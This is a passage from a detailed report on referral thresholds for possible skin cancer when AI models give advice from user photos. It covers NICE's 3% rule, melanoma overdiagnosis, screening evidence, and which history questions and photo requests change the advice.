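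As an invented example, suppose that seeing a doctor now instead of in six months lowers a person's chance of dying of their melanoma by 2 percentage points, and that someone who dies of it loses 30 years of life. B is then 0.6 years, or 219 days. If an unneeded visit is as bad as losing one day, the ratio is 219 and the threshold is about 0.5%. If it is as bad as losing a week, because it often leads to a biopsy and some anxious waiting, the ratio is 31 and the threshold is about 3%. Reasonable people could hold either view, so their thresholds could differ sixfold.

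### The 3% figure in England

The best-known threshold for cancer referral is the 3% risk that the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) used to write *Suspected cancer* (2015, last updated April 2026). GPs in England use this guideline to decide whom to refer urgently.

NICE's committee settled on 3% by agreement rather than calculating it from a ratio of benefit to harm. According to the National Collaborating Centre for Cancer's *Suspected cancer* (2014), a draft of the full guideline, few of the previous guideline's recommendations corresponded to a risk below 5%, and the committee wanted a lower figure so that more patients would get an early diagnosis. It weighed this against anxiety, the side effects of tests and the load on clinics, but found no good economic studies to help. NICE has since described the approach as consensus-based but pragmatic. The 3% figure implies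 the ratio of 32, which nobody seems to have defended directly.

For skin cancer, the guideline gives GPs these rules:

| What the GP suspects | What NICE recommends |
| --- | --- |
| Melanoma | Refer urgently if a suspicious pigmented lesion scores 3 or more on a checklist, or if dermoscopy suggests melanoma |
| Nodular melanoma (a fast-growing type) | Consider an urgent referral, whether or not the lesion is pigmented |
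| Squamous cell carcinoma | Consider an urgent referral |
| Basal cell carcinoma | Consider a non-urgent referral, or an urgent one only if the lesion's site or size makes delay a particular concern |

The checklist gives two points each for a change in size, an irregular shape and an irregular colour, and one point each for a width of 7 mm or more, inflammation, oozing and a change in sensation. A mole that has grown over the summer and darkened on one side scores at least 4, so a GP following the rule would refer the patient urgently on that score alone. In the 2014 draft, "urgently" meant an appointment within two weeks. In 2023, NHS England replaced that target with one of 28 days from referral to a diagnosis or an all-clear.

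The evidence for the cut-off of 3 comes from a study of suspicious pigmented lesions in general practice, in which 33 of the 969 lesions that scored 3 or more were melanomas. That is 3.4%, just above the threshold. But 3.4% is an average over everyone who scored at least 3, including people with very alarming moles. Subtracting the study's running totals from each other gives the risk at each score:

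| Checklist score | Lesions | Melanomas | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 113 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 252 | 3 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 284 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 226 | 6 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 207 | 6 | 2.9% |
| 6 or more | 252 | 21 | 8.3% |

Pauker and Kassirer's threshold applies to the individual deciding whether to see a doctor. None of the 284 lesions that scored exactly 3 was a melanoma, and even allowing for chance, their true risk was probably below 1.5%. NICE's rule is therefore more cautious in practice than "3%" suggests. But the numbers are small, and the committee thought the evidence for melanoma was limited and of questionable quality.

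The average risk among people whom GPs refer is higher than the minimum. *Response*, a published reply about a skin-assessment system called DERM, cites national data showing that 6.5% to 8.5% of urgent skin referrals in the UK between 2009 and 2021 turned out to be melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma or a rare skin cancer.

An assistant shouldn't simply copy the 3% risk threshold, because NICE set it for GPs who have already examined the patient and are deciding whether to use a specialist's urgent appointment. A user in England would see a GP first, which costs less, and the GP can rule out many harmless lesions at that visit. NICE exempted tests that GPs can do themselves from the 3% threshold, partly because those tests refine the estimate of risk. By the same logic, a threshold of 1% or lower seems reasonable for advising a GP visit. In countries where people book directly with a dermatologist,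 a threshold nearer 2% or 3% is easier to defend.

### When a photo can change the advice

A photo affects the decision only if it moves the estimated chance of cancer across the threshold. With Gemini 3.1 Pro's lists of three diagnoses, a flag multiplied the odds of cancer by about 1.05 and an all-clear by about 0.82. If the threshold is 3%, a flag can lift someone over it only if their prior probability was at least 2.85%, and an all-clear can bring someone below it only if their prior was no more than about 3.65%. For everyone outside that range, the right advice is the same whether Gemini flags the photo or clears it.

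The same calculation for other assistants gives wider ranges:

| Reader of the photo | Priors for which the reading can change the advice, with a 3% threshold |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (three diagnoses) | 2.85% to 3.65% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 (three diagnoses) | 2.6% to 3.9% |
| GPT-5 (one verdict) | 1.1% to 4.7% |
| Gemini 3 (one verdict) | 0.4% to 5.3% |
| Hypothetical assistant with 81% sensitivity and 80% specificity | 0.8% to 12% |

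The lower end of Gemini 3's range is very uncertain.

Lowering the threshold shifts the range of priors in which the model's reading can change the advice, but doesn't widen it much. With a 0.5% threshold, the range for Gemini 3.1 Pro is only about 0.47% to 0.61%. The reading makes no difference for a user with a 1% prior, who should see a doctor even after an all-clear if the threshold is 0.5%, and needn't go even after a flag if it is 3%.

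Above all, an assistant must not let a weak all-clear from a photo outweigh a worrying history. If someone's history alone puts their chance of cancer at 10%, an all-clear would have to multiply the odds by less than 0.28 to bring that chance below 3%. An all-clear from the best assistant tested multiplied them by 0.55. Someone whose mole has been growing and bleeding should therefore get the same advice however the mole looks in the photo. The assistant can still usefully describe what it sees, but it shouldn't tell this person that they can wait because the mole looks even.

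When the user has given no history, the assistant should give a worrying photo more weight than this symmetry suggests, because its prior estimate of the risk is a guess. It can ask whether the spot has changed before it advises anything.

### How soon

An assistant can usually give at least three pieces of advice: watch the lesion and photograph it again, make a routine appointment, or see someone within about two weeks. The formula still works if the assistant applies it to each step up in urgency in turn, with H as the extra harm of the more urgent option and B as its extra benefit. The ratios in this table are invented, but their order should be right.

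| Step up | Melanoma: B ÷ H | Threshold | Basal cell carcinoma: B ÷ H | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From watching to a routine visit | 200 | 0.5% | 20 | 4.8% |
| From a routine visit to one within two weeks | 32 | 3% | 1 | 50% |

With these figures, a 1% chance of melanoma justifies a routine visit and a 5% chance justifies an urgent one, but a bump with a 40% chance of being a basal cell carcinoma can wait for a routine appointment. Using clinical judgement, NICE's committee similarly decided that urgent referral was a poor use of resources for most basal cell carcinomas.

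When a lesion could be more than one kind of cancer, the expected benefits of a visit for each cancer should be added together. For example, a spot might have a 0.2% chance of being a melanoma and a 4% chance of being a basal cell carcinoma. Neither chance alone reaches its threshold for a routine visit, but together they give an expected benefit of 0.002 × 200 + 0.04 × 20 = 1.2. This exceeds the expected harm of about 0.96, so a routine visit is worthwhile. The same calculation for an urgent visit gives only about 0.1, so there is no reason to hurry.

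Matching the urgency to the type of cancer only works if the assistant can tell the cancers apart. In Lynch's test, GPT-6 Astra answered "basal cell carcinoma" for 47% of the melanomas and 36% of the other lesions, so that answer was not evidence against melanoma. Until assistants can tell the cancers apart more reliably, they should base the urgency on the most dangerous diagnosis that remains reasonably likely.

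Watching a spot for changes is risky mainly because of nodular melanoma. Most melanomas grow outwards across the skin for months or years before they grow down into it, which gives people time to notice them. A nodular melanoma grows downwards almost from the start and can thicken by about half a millimetre in a month. Thickness is one of the best predictors of whether a melanoma will spread to other parts of the body, so a very curable cancer can become dangerous during a two-month wait.

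Nodular melanomas are also easy to underrate because many are round, even and a single colour, and some are pink or red. A small, smooth, pink bump that has grown for a month scores 2 on NICE's checklist, which is below the cut-off, and the checklist is meant for pigmented lesions. NICE covers this gap with a separate recommendation for nodular melanoma. An assistant should make a similar exception and advise an urgent visit for a firm, raised lesion that has kept growing for several weeks, even if its shape and colour are regular.

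Watching is reasonable for a flat spot that has no warning signs and that the person had never noticed before. A second photo may show whether the spot has changed. For patients below the threshold for referral, NICE tells doctors to explain that the risk of cancer is low and to provide safety-netting.

### What a false alarm costs

An unneeded visit can mean time off work and, in some countries, a fee. There is little evidence on scars and worry. For *Skin Cancer* (2023), the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an expert panel on preventive care, reviewed the harms and found only two small studies. In one, 45 patients judged the cosmetic result poor at 7% of the sites where a doctor had shaved off a lesion. In the other, of 187 people, screening and any resulting biopsies had no significant psychological effects five and eight months later.

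The second finding is mildly reassuring about lasting distress. It can't rule out several weeks of worry between a chatbot's warning and a dermatologist's all-clear, because the researchers measured people's mood long after such a wait would have ended.

Each unneeded urgent appointment makes other patients wait slightly longer. This may be the greatest harm of advising too many of them, and individual users don't see it. *Primary Care Skin Lesion Referrals Assessed via Teledermatology*, a British study, reports that patients on the routine pathway waited more than six months for specialist imaging. Biopsies confirmed a high-risk cancer (melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma) in 2.7% of them, so these patients had cancer while they waited.

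If a clinic can't add appointments, seeing one person sooner means seeing someone else later. This does good only if the first person is more likely to have a dangerous cancer than the person they displace. In that clinic, the break-even chance of a dangerous cancer would be about 2.7%. This is close to NICE's 3% by coincidence, but it shows that a clinic can use a threshold of this size without putting a low value on life. A clinic with spare appointments could sensibly use a much lower threshold.

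Urgent referrals can also be delayed. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy and Challenges of the Two-Week Wait Referral Pathway*, a small British audit, 9 of 35 sampled patients waited longer than the promised two weeks, and one waited 35 days. GPs made about 2.4 million urgent referrals across all suspected cancers in 2019/20, according to *Trends and variation in urgent referrals for suspected cancer 2009/2010–2019/2020*, so even a modest percentage increase caused by chatbots would add many patients.

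### Overdiagnosis

H. Gilbert Welch, Benjamin Mazer and Adewole Adamson argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that finding a melanoma often doesn't benefit the patient. Americans are now six times as likely to be diagnosed with melanoma as in 1975, but deaths stayed roughly flat for decades. If most of the extra melanomas had been dangerous, deaths should have risen too.

Sunlight doesn't seem to explain the increase. In Undark's *Are We Screening Too Much for Skin Cancer?* (2021), Adamson said that exposure to ultraviolet light roughly doubles the risk of melanoma. Even if nobody had been sunburnt in the 1970s and everyone had today, the rate would only have doubled. The three authors instead blame "diagnostic scrutiny". *Are primary care physicians overdiagnosing cutaneous melanoma?* (Lin, 2021) summarises this as doctors examining more skin, biopsying less suspicious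 moles, and labelling as cancer some tissue that they would once have called benign. When pathologists re-examined samples from the late 1980s two decades later, they often changed a benign diagnosis to a malignant one.

Earlier evidence supports this. *Skin biopsy rates and incidence of melanoma*, published in the *BMJ* in 2005, found that every 1,000 additional biopsies were associated with about 7 additional melanoma diagnoses, all at an early stage. More biopsies were not associated with any change in the number of advanced melanomas.

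Estimates of melanoma overdiagnosis are high but rough. Adamson and colleagues calculated that more than half of melanoma diagnoses in white Americans may be overdiagnoses, according to The ASCO Post's *Melanoma Overdiagnoses May Be Rising Among White U.S. Patients*. *Trends in histological subtypes of cutaneous melanoma in the Netherlands* cites a review that attributes half of the rise in incidence to overdiagnosis. This is a smaller claim, because half of the rise is fewer cases than half of all diagnoses.

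Many dermatologists object. In Undark's article, Martin Weinstock of Brown University accepted that some overdiagnosis occurs, but he thinks ultraviolet light has also caused a real increase in melanoma. He noted that studies of sun exposure rely on people's memories, so the doubling is uncertain. If reducing deaths requires too many biopsies, he said, "that's a price that's worth paying". Bruce Thiers, then president of the American Academy of Dermatology, said that removing a doubtful spot was well worth it for peace of mind. In an article on MDedge, a medical news site, the dermatologist David Polsky said that awareness of melanoma is associated with earlier diagnosis, when simple surgery can cure it.

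Polsky's point doesn't settle much, because overdiagnosis would also produce more early diagnoses. A better reply is that improved outcomes could have offset a real rise in melanoma, leaving deaths flat. *Deceptive Measures of "Success" in Early Cancer Detection* sets out this possibility alongside overdiagnosis. But to explain the whole American pattern, the true number of melanomas would have had to rise sixfold while the share that were fatal fell to about a sixth of its earlier level, at a matching pace over decades. Effective drugs for advanced melanoma arrived too late to account for most of that fall. Real increases and earlier surgery probably explain some of the gap between diagnoses and deaths. *An epidemiologic analysis of melanoma overdiagnosis in the United States, 1975–2017* (2021) found long-term falls in deaths among younger people, and relatively more overdiagnosis among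 women and for melanoma in situ.

Direct evidence of overdiagnosis in individual patients is hard to find. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* describes almost 1,000 patients under 44 with a particular kind of thin melanoma, none of whom died of it within seven years, and presents this as direct evidence of overdiagnosis. But these patients had presumably had their melanomas removed, and we would also expect no deaths if the melanomas were dangerous and surgery cured them all.

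Overdiagnosis raises the referral threshold because it makes B smaller. If half of the melanomas that an assistant helps to find would never have caused harm, the average benefit of finding one falls by at least half. Halving the benefit reduces the ratio from 32 to 16 and raises the threshold from 3% to about 6%. People diagnosed with harmless melanomas also suffer harms that H doesn't include. Adamson mentions difficulty getting life insurance, guilt at having supposedly caused the cancer, and giving up time outdoors.

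### Screening and a worried user

Most of this dispute concerns screening, in which a doctor checks the skin of people who have no complaint. The evidence that screening saves lives is weak. The USPSTF reviewed a programme that screened 360,288 people in one German region. Five years after the programme, melanoma deaths there had fallen by 49% compared with surrounding areas, but after ten years they had returned to about their starting level. After Germany introduced screening nationwide, its melanoma death rate rose from 2.7 to 3.4 per 100,000 people, a larger rise than in other European countries.

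A third German study compared people who took part in the national programme with people who didn't. Screened people initially appeared much less likely to die of melanoma, but the difference shrank after the researchers adjusted for other factors, including the fact that earlier diagnosis lengthens measured survival even if it doesn't delay death. None of these studies assigned people to screening at random.

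The USPSTF's current position, from April 2023, is that the evidence is insufficient to recommend for or against screening adolescents and adults who have no symptoms. Welch, Mazer and Adamson recommend against screening the whole population.

Neither position is a reason for someone with a changing mole to avoid seeing a doctor. The USPSTF explicitly excludes people with symptoms, such as a change in a growth's size, shape or colour, from its statement on screening. When Undark's reporter mentioned telling her doctor about odd skin growths, Adamson said this was entirely appropriate. *Melanoma Screening and Mortality* even suggests reducing overdiagnosis by emphasising a history of change as the reason to biopsy, and by discouraging biopsies of small, symptomless patches that doctors find during surveillance. A person who asks an assistant about a mole because it has grown is reporting such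 a change.

However, someone who gets an answer about one worrying mole may go on to photograph the rest, because extra photos take little effort. The assistant is then screening. If it flags one in five harmless lesions, as the app in Sangers and colleagues' study did for lesions that had worried nobody, a person who sends 30 ordinary moles can expect about six flags, and hardly anyone would get none. Those moles were also much less likely to be cancer to begin with than the mole that first caused concern. The assistant should therefore be slower to flag them on appearance alone, and it shouldn't encourage users at ordinary risk to photograph every mole they have.

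### Sending everyone to a doctor

The simplest policy would be to advise everyone who sends a photo to see a doctor. No one would be falsely reassured, and the assistant wouldn't need to interpret the photo. The following table shows how the policy performs for 1,000 users, of whom 20 have cancer. The last three columns show the total benefit minus the total harm, measured in unneeded visits.

| Who gets advice to see a doctor | Cancers | Harmless lesions | B = 32 H | B = 50 H | B = 200 H |
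| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | 20 | 980 | −340 | 20 | 3,020 |
| Those Gemini 3.1 Pro would flag | 16 | 756 | −244 | 44 | 2,444 |
| Those flagged by an assistant with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity | 18 | 196 | 380 | 704 | 3,404 |

If a needed visit is worth 32 unneeded ones, sending everyone does more harm than sending nobody. At 50 it roughly breaks even, and at 200 it is clearly better than relying on Gemini's flags. The policy is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who thinks that visits cost little and who has only a poor reader of photos. A good reader beats it in every column. (A later section turns this kind of sum into a score called net benefit.)

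Some economic evidence supports sending more people to a doctor. In its guideline, the National Collaborating Centre for Cancer discusses a British analysis of MoleMate, a skin scanner for GPs. Adding the scanner to usual care cost £18 more per patient and gained about 0.01 years of healthy life, or roughly £1,900 per year gained, far below the £20,000 that NICE generally accepts. But in the trial behind the analysis, the scanner's only statistically significant effect on accuracy was to lower specificity. The Centre concluded that "over-referring" might itself be cost-effective, and that GPs could do it without buying a scanner. The guideline committee considered the results too uncertain to use.

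The table probably makes the policy of sending everyone to a doctor look better than it is, because it assumes that the thousandth visit does no more harm than the first. In practice, waits get longer as more people seek appointments. Users would also learn that the advice is always the same, and some would stop following it. Worst of all, an assistant that gives everyone the same advice can't single out the person with a bleeding, growing lump and tell them to go this week.

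A visit also doesn't guarantee that a doctor will find the cancer. According to the evidence the USPSTF used, clinicians who examine the skin by eye detect 40% to 70% of melanomas. These figures come from examinations of people in general, and a doctor should do better when a patient points out a particular mole.

A more defensible policy is to advise a doctor's visit for everyone whose lesion has changed, bled, failed to heal or kept growing, whatever the photo looks like, and to be more selective with the rest. Current assistants would have to decide mostly from the history. A routine visit is still sensible for a user who has no warning signs but remains worried, since a doctor's reassurance has some value and reduces H.

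### Access, cost and the user's wishes

If a visit costs one user a bus fare and another a week's wages, H differs between them, so by the formula their thresholds should differ too. B can also differ, because someone who can see a doctor but can't afford a biopsy or surgery gains less from going. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (2017) shows that the threshold also depends on the chance that treatment succeeds.

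Both effects raise the threshold for people with poor access to care, so an assistant that followed the formula strictly would advise poorer users not to see a doctor about moles that it would tell richer users to have examined. This might be correct for each individual, but it would widen existing health gaps. The USPSTF notes, for example, that people with darker skin are often diagnosed at a later stage, and gives access to care as one possible reason.

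When a user may struggle to pay for care, it seems better for an assistant to keep the same threshold for advising a visit and suggest other options, such as a family doctor instead of a dermatologist, a remote consultation, a community clinic or a free skin check. It can also give the user the same risk estimate it would give anyone else and let them decide whether the visit is worth the cost. Guessing a user's income from how they write and making the advice less urgent without telling them would be much harder to justify.

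Long waits for appointments are a reason to book early. If the assistant advises watching a mole for six weeks before booking, and the next appointment is then 50 days away, a doctor won't see the mole for about three months. The person could instead book now, take a second photo while waiting, and cancel if a doctor sees them sooner.

The user's own wishes are easier to include in the calculation. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for how heavily a patient weighs the harms against the consequences of the disease. With a starting ratio of 32, the threshold is about 6% for someone who minds an unneeded visit twice as much as most people, and about 1.5% for someone who minds it half as much. Two people whose moles each have a 3% chance of being cancer could therefore reasonably make different choices.

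An assistant usually doesn't know these preferences, and a user who says "I hate doctors" may fear bad news rather than the visit. The 6% figure also applies only if the person understands the harm a delay could cause. For a lesion with strong warning signs, the chance of cancer may exceed either threshold, and the advice should stay the same even if the user would prefer to wait.

NICE's committee agreed that children should be referred at a cancer risk well below the 3% used for adults, because a child who is cured gains more years of life than an adult. It didn't set a specific number. The guideline also tells doctors to consider referring a child whose parent is persistently worried about the child's symptoms, even when the cause is most likely benign.

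## What to ask the user, and how the answers can mislead

People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms often leave out the details that matter most. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Doctors helped write ten scenarios, from a common cold to a bleed on the brain. Each participant had to work out what might be wrong and what to do, as if it had happened at home. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to use a chatbot (a GPT, Llama or Command R+ model) and told the others to use any source they liked.

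| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbots tested alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a chatbot | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than people without one. About half of the mistakes seemed to come from users typing in too little information, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). One user mentioned severe stomach pain but not where it was or how often it came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion when the correct answer was gallstones. Some of the problem also came from the chatbots, which often mixed good and bad suggestions that users struggled to tell apart, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026).

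Small differences in wording changed the advice a lot. Two participants with the same scenario both reported a bad headache, a stiff neck and pain from light. GPT-4o told one to rest in a dark room. It told the other, who added that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, to go to the emergency department. The sudden onset justified more urgent advice, but the first message was already alarming enough to need a follow-up question.

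Accuracy was lower after a conversation than when the chatbots were given the whole scenario, by about 60 percentage points for naming the condition but only about 12 for choosing what to do. Even with the whole scenario, the chatbots chose the wrong action 44% of the time, so better questions would have fixed only part of the problem with the advice. The scenarios were invented, and the models are now old. OpenAI told the New York Times, whose report The Star reprinted, that its current models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question.

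### Questions that can change the advice

A question is worth asking if at least one plausible answer would change what the assistant advises. For a skin lesion, these are the best candidates:

- Has it changed, and over how long? Growth over weeks or months is a warning sign. Slow change over many years fits a seborrhoeic keratosis better, though it doesn't rule out cancer.
- Has it bled, crusted or failed to heal? A basal cell carcinoma can look like a scratch in a photo, but a scratch heals.
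- How old are you?
- Have you had skin cancer before?
- Do you have a condition, or take a drug, that weakens your immune system? Squamous cell carcinoma is much more common in people who do, and more likely to spread.
- Has a parent, sibling or child had melanoma?
- Does it look different from your other moles? NHS Scotland calls this the "Ugly Duckling sign" and treats it as a particular concern if the lesion is also changing.

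An assistant should usually ask about change and bleeding first, because a "yes" to either can justify a visit whatever the person's background. Age, medical history and family history mainly affect how likely cancer was before considering the spot itself. For instance, if a family history doubled someone's risk from 1% to 2%, it would change the advice only if the referral threshold lay between the two.

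It probably helps to ask about each sign by name. *A systematic review of the frequency of features of the seven‐point checklist* (Congdon and Davis, 2023) reviewed seven studies and compared how often patients and clinicians had noticed each sign in confirmed melanomas. Clinicians recorded a change in size in 72% to 78% of the melanomas, and patients reported one in 33% to 74%. The 74% figure came from the study whose interviewers had asked directly about the signs on a checklist. In a study that relied on a questionnaire with a free-text box, the figure was 39%. The studies also differed in their patients and definitions, so the way of asking may explain only part of this gap.

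Many people with melanoma don't report that it has grown, so a user's answer that a mole hasn't changed is weak reassurance, especially if the mole is on their back, where they rarely see it.

### What the checklists add

Two checklists cover most of the visible signs. Public campaigns mostly use ABCDE, which stands for asymmetry, irregular border, varied colour, a diameter over 6 mm, and evolving (changing). GPs in England use the weighted seven-point checklist described in the previous section and refer urgently at 3 or more points.

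The table shows how much each sign on the seven-point checklist changes the odds of melanoma. The likelihood ratios are calculated from the figures Congdon and Davis give for the study behind NICE's cut-off. In that study, GPs assessed 1,436 pigmented lesions, 36 of which were melanomas.

| Sign | ABCDE letter | Points | Ratio if present | Ratio if absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irregular colour | C | 2 | 1.8 | 0.27 |
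| Irregular shape or border | A, B | 2 | 2.1 | 0.46 |
| Change in size | E | 2 | 1.5 | 0.53 |
| Large diameter | D | 1 | 1.6 | 0.48 |
| Oozing or crusting | – | 1 | 2.0 | 0.89 |
| Inflammation | – | 1 | 1.9 | 0.92 |
| Itch or altered sensation | – | 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

These estimates are all rough because they are based on only 36 melanomas. Still, no single sign much more than doubled the odds of melanoma, and itching didn't help the GPs identify it. The absence of oozing or crusting is barely reassuring, because about four in five of the melanomas had neither.

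Published figures for the diagnostic value of change vary widely. A review, *Melanoma Skin Cancer*, gives "evolving" a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 90%, so a "yes" would multiply the odds by 8.4. In the GP study, a change in size multiplied them by 1.5. Nearly half of the harmless lesions in that study had also changed in size, which probably explains much of the difference. Patients may have gone to the GP because they noticed the change, and people who photograph a mole for a chatbot are likely to resemble them.

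Even the smaller ratio can change the advice, though. About 3.8% of the lesions that had changed in size were melanomas, compared with about 1.3% of those that hadn't, and NICE's 3% threshold lies between the two.

The whole checklist is better than any one sign at ruling out melanoma. At a cut-off of 3, it had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 33%. *Diagnosing malignant melanoma in ambulatory care*, a review by Harrington, Clyne and colleagues, gives the same figures. A score below 3 therefore cut the odds of melanoma to about a quarter of what they had been, which is stronger evidence against melanoma than any that Bhagwat's or Andrei's team got from an assistant reading a photo. But a GP had examined each lesion in person, and an assistant scoring the checklist from a photo and the user's recollections would presumably do worse.

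The low specificity is a problem because two thirds of all the lesions scored 3 or more. A cut-off of 4 would have raised specificity to 53% without missing any more melanomas, since no lesion that scored exactly 3 was a melanoma.

*A Narrative Review of Current Knowledge on Cutaneous Melanoma* puts the sensitivity of ABCDE at 83% to 93% and its specificity at 70% to 91%. These ranges look better than the GP figures but aren't directly comparable with them. Harrington and colleagues reviewed 51 studies of melanoma checklists and similar rules, and only 5 took place in primary care. Lesions in specialist clinics may be easier to classify.

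### Melanomas that the checklists miss

The ABCDE criteria often miss nodular melanomas because of their even shape and colour, and 20% to 30% have little or no pigment, according to *Metastatic Nodular Melanoma with Angiosarcomatous Transdifferentiation*. They often appear on previously normal skin in men over 50 with no family history, few moles and no other known risk factors. In these cases, the answers to questions about risk factors can be falsely reassuring. The most useful questions are whether the lump is new, whether it feels firm, and whether it is still growing.

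About 8% of melanomas are unpigmented, and doctors often diagnose them late or wrongly, according to *Amelanotic Melanoma*. A pink spot can't get points for irregular brown and black coloring on the seven-point checklist, so a low score isn't evidence that the spot is harmless.

Melanomas also grow on the palms and soles and under the nails. Melanomas in these places make up a larger share of cases in people with dark skin, and assistants already identify skin cancers less accurately in this group. Congdon and Davis left out studies of lesions in these places, so their figures can't show how well the seven signs work there. A dark line in a nail doesn't have a border to inspect as a mole does, and the user may blame it on an injury. An assistant should ask whether there was an injury and whether the mark is growing out with the nail, as a bruise should.

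### Whether a history improves the reading

Two studies of DermFlow, a commercial dermatology assistant, seem to show that knowing the patient's history greatly improves diagnosis. The first, *Validation of a Dermatology-Focused Multimodal Large Language Model* (Mijares, Jairath and colleagues, 2025), used photos of 68 biopsied pigmented lesions from clinics in Indiana: 49 melanomas, 15 atypical moles or similar growths, and 4 benign lesions. DermFlow received each photo with the patient's history, while Claude Sonnet 4, the general model DermFlow is built on, received only the photo.

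| | DermFlow | Claude Sonnet 4 | Clinicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First diagnosis in the right category | 32 of 68 | 6 of 68 | 26 of 68 |
| Right category anywhere on the list | 63 of 68 | 50 of 68 | 49 of 68 |
| Biopsy advised | 65 of 68 | 56 of 68 | 68 of 68 |

DermFlow was given the histories and Claude was not, but DermFlow also had extra training on skin conditions and a different setting for how much its answers vary. Any of these three differences could have caused the gap between the two systems, so the comparison can't show that the gap reflects the value of the history, as Mijares and colleagues conclude. They could have isolated the effect of the history by giving it to Claude too, or by running DermFlow without it.

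The scores need careful interpretation. The three categories were benign, atypical and malignant, so a system that always answered "melanoma" would have put 49 first diagnoses in the right category, far more than DermFlow did. DermFlow's reported specificity of 89.5% is based on counting a lesion as correctly classified if the right category appeared anywhere on the list, even beside melanoma, but DermFlow advised a biopsy for all but three lesions. Under the same scoring rule, the clinicians "missed" 16 melanomas, though they had biopsied all of them.

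Jairath had also given clinical input to DermFlow's development, and DermFlow itself screened out photos that weren't good enough to include. These are reasons to want an independent test, though they don't show that the results are wrong.

The second study, *Validation of a Dermatology-Focused Multimodal Image-and-Data Assistant in Diagnosis and Management* (2026), has the same flaw. DermFlow asked its own questions about 87 images and listed the right diagnosis for 86% of them, compared with 24% for Claude, which was again given only the images. The researchers answered DermFlow's questions from a script they had written to be typical of each diagnosis, so the answers may have hinted strongly at the diagnosis. They argue that the two systems had equal underlying ability, because their treatment plans were equally good when both had the same information. But that information included the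 correct diagnosis, so the plans can't show whether Claude would have reached it from the history. Two of the paper's authors had helped develop DermFlow.

The hospital test by Jiang and colleagues is better evidence because it compared the same model, GPT-4.1, with and without the referring doctor's note, and the note raised its score. But such notes are more complete than most users' messages, and extra details don't help every model. In Dolphin and Knowles' test, they improved Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with dermatologists but reduced Gemini 3 Flash's. The strongest argument for asking questions is that a single photo can't show growth, and growth can justify a visit even if the assistant's reading of the picture doesn't improve.

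### Asking for a second photo

Many photos that people take of their own skin are hard to judge. Three dermatologists reviewed each of 716 cases in SCIN, the collection of public photos that Dolphin and Knowles used. All three considered the images good enough to assess in only 318 cases (44%). At least one dermatologist disagreed about the rest, but those photos weren't necessarily useless. Most cases were rashes and other conditions, so the figure for single moles could be quite different.

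Test results tend not to reflect this problem. Dolphin and Knowles used only cases that all three dermatologists could assess, and Mijares and colleagues excluded blurred and obstructed photos. But better photos may not close much of the gap between test results and ordinary use. Earlier research that Dolphin and Knowles cite found that models make more errors on patients' photos mainly because the mix of conditions is different, not because the images are worse.

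If the first photo is poor, the assistant can ask for another with specific instructions:

- **Focus.** Phones often can't focus very close up, so the person should hold the phone a little further away, tap the lesion on the screen and crop the picture afterwards. The edge of the lesion should be sharp.
- **Light.** Daylight from a window works well. Flash can leave a white glare on the part that matters, and a shadow can look like a second colour.
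- **Scale.** A ruler or coin beside the lesion shows its width, which people often misjudge.
- **A wider view.** A picture from about arm's length shows where the lesion is and whether it looks like its neighbours.

Resolution is rarely the problem. The minimum in the Indiana study was 1280 × 720 pixels, which almost any recent phone exceeds.

An older photo may be more useful than a new one. Many people have a holiday photo that shows the same shoulder or calf, and it can be more reliable than memory for telling whether a mole is new.

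If the second photo is no better, the assistant should say that it can't assess the lesion, then base its advice on the history. It shouldn't treat an unreadable photo as evidence that the lesion is harmless. If a lump has been growing for a month, the assistant shouldn't wait for a sharper photo before giving advice.

### When to stop asking

An assistant should stop asking and advise a visit once no remaining answer could make its advice less urgent. On the seven-point checklist, for example, answers can only add points. A mole that has grown and has an irregular colour scores 4, and no answer about itching or relatives can lower the score below 3.

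Some findings are enough without a score. Besides possible nodular melanomas, GPs refer people urgently for an unexplained new line in a nail or a line that has changed, according to Cancer Research UK. Guidance from NHS Scotland is that any one feature on the checklist is adequate if the doctor has strong concerns about cancer. For an assistant, a workable list would be:

- a pigmented lesion that already scores 3 or more from the photo and the user's message
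- a firm, raised lump of any colour that has kept growing for several weeks
- a new or changing dark line in a nail with no clear cause, or a new or changing dark patch on a palm or sole
- a growing, crusted or tender lump, particularly in someone with a weakened immune system.

A sore that hasn't healed after about a month also justifies a visit without more questions, though usually a routine one.

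When nothing on the list applies, the assistant still shouldn't interview the user at length, because some people will leave before the end. It can give provisional advice in its first reply, along with the two or three questions most likely to change that advice. If the answers are all reassuring and the lesion looks ordinary, further questions about rare risk factors will seldom change the advice.

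### "My doctor said it was fine"

Users also offer opinions, and an assistant has to judge how much evidence each provides. A doctor's all-clear provides some. Harrington and colleagues describe a trial in which primary care doctors took a one-day course and then decided which skin lesions to refer. Their sensitivity was 54% with the naked eye and 79% with dermoscopy. Specificity was about 72% with dermoscopy and apparently no higher without it. On those figures, an all-clear multiplies the odds that a lesion needed referral by roughly 0.64 with the naked eye and 0.29 with dermoscopy.

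If those ratios also held for cancer, a 10% chance would fall to about 6.6% after a naked-eye all-clear and about 3.1% after dermoscopy, both still above NICE's threshold. The remark should lower the estimate, but it can't outweigh a worrying history. A benign biopsy result is much stronger evidence, provided it was for the same lesion and the doctor removed all of it.

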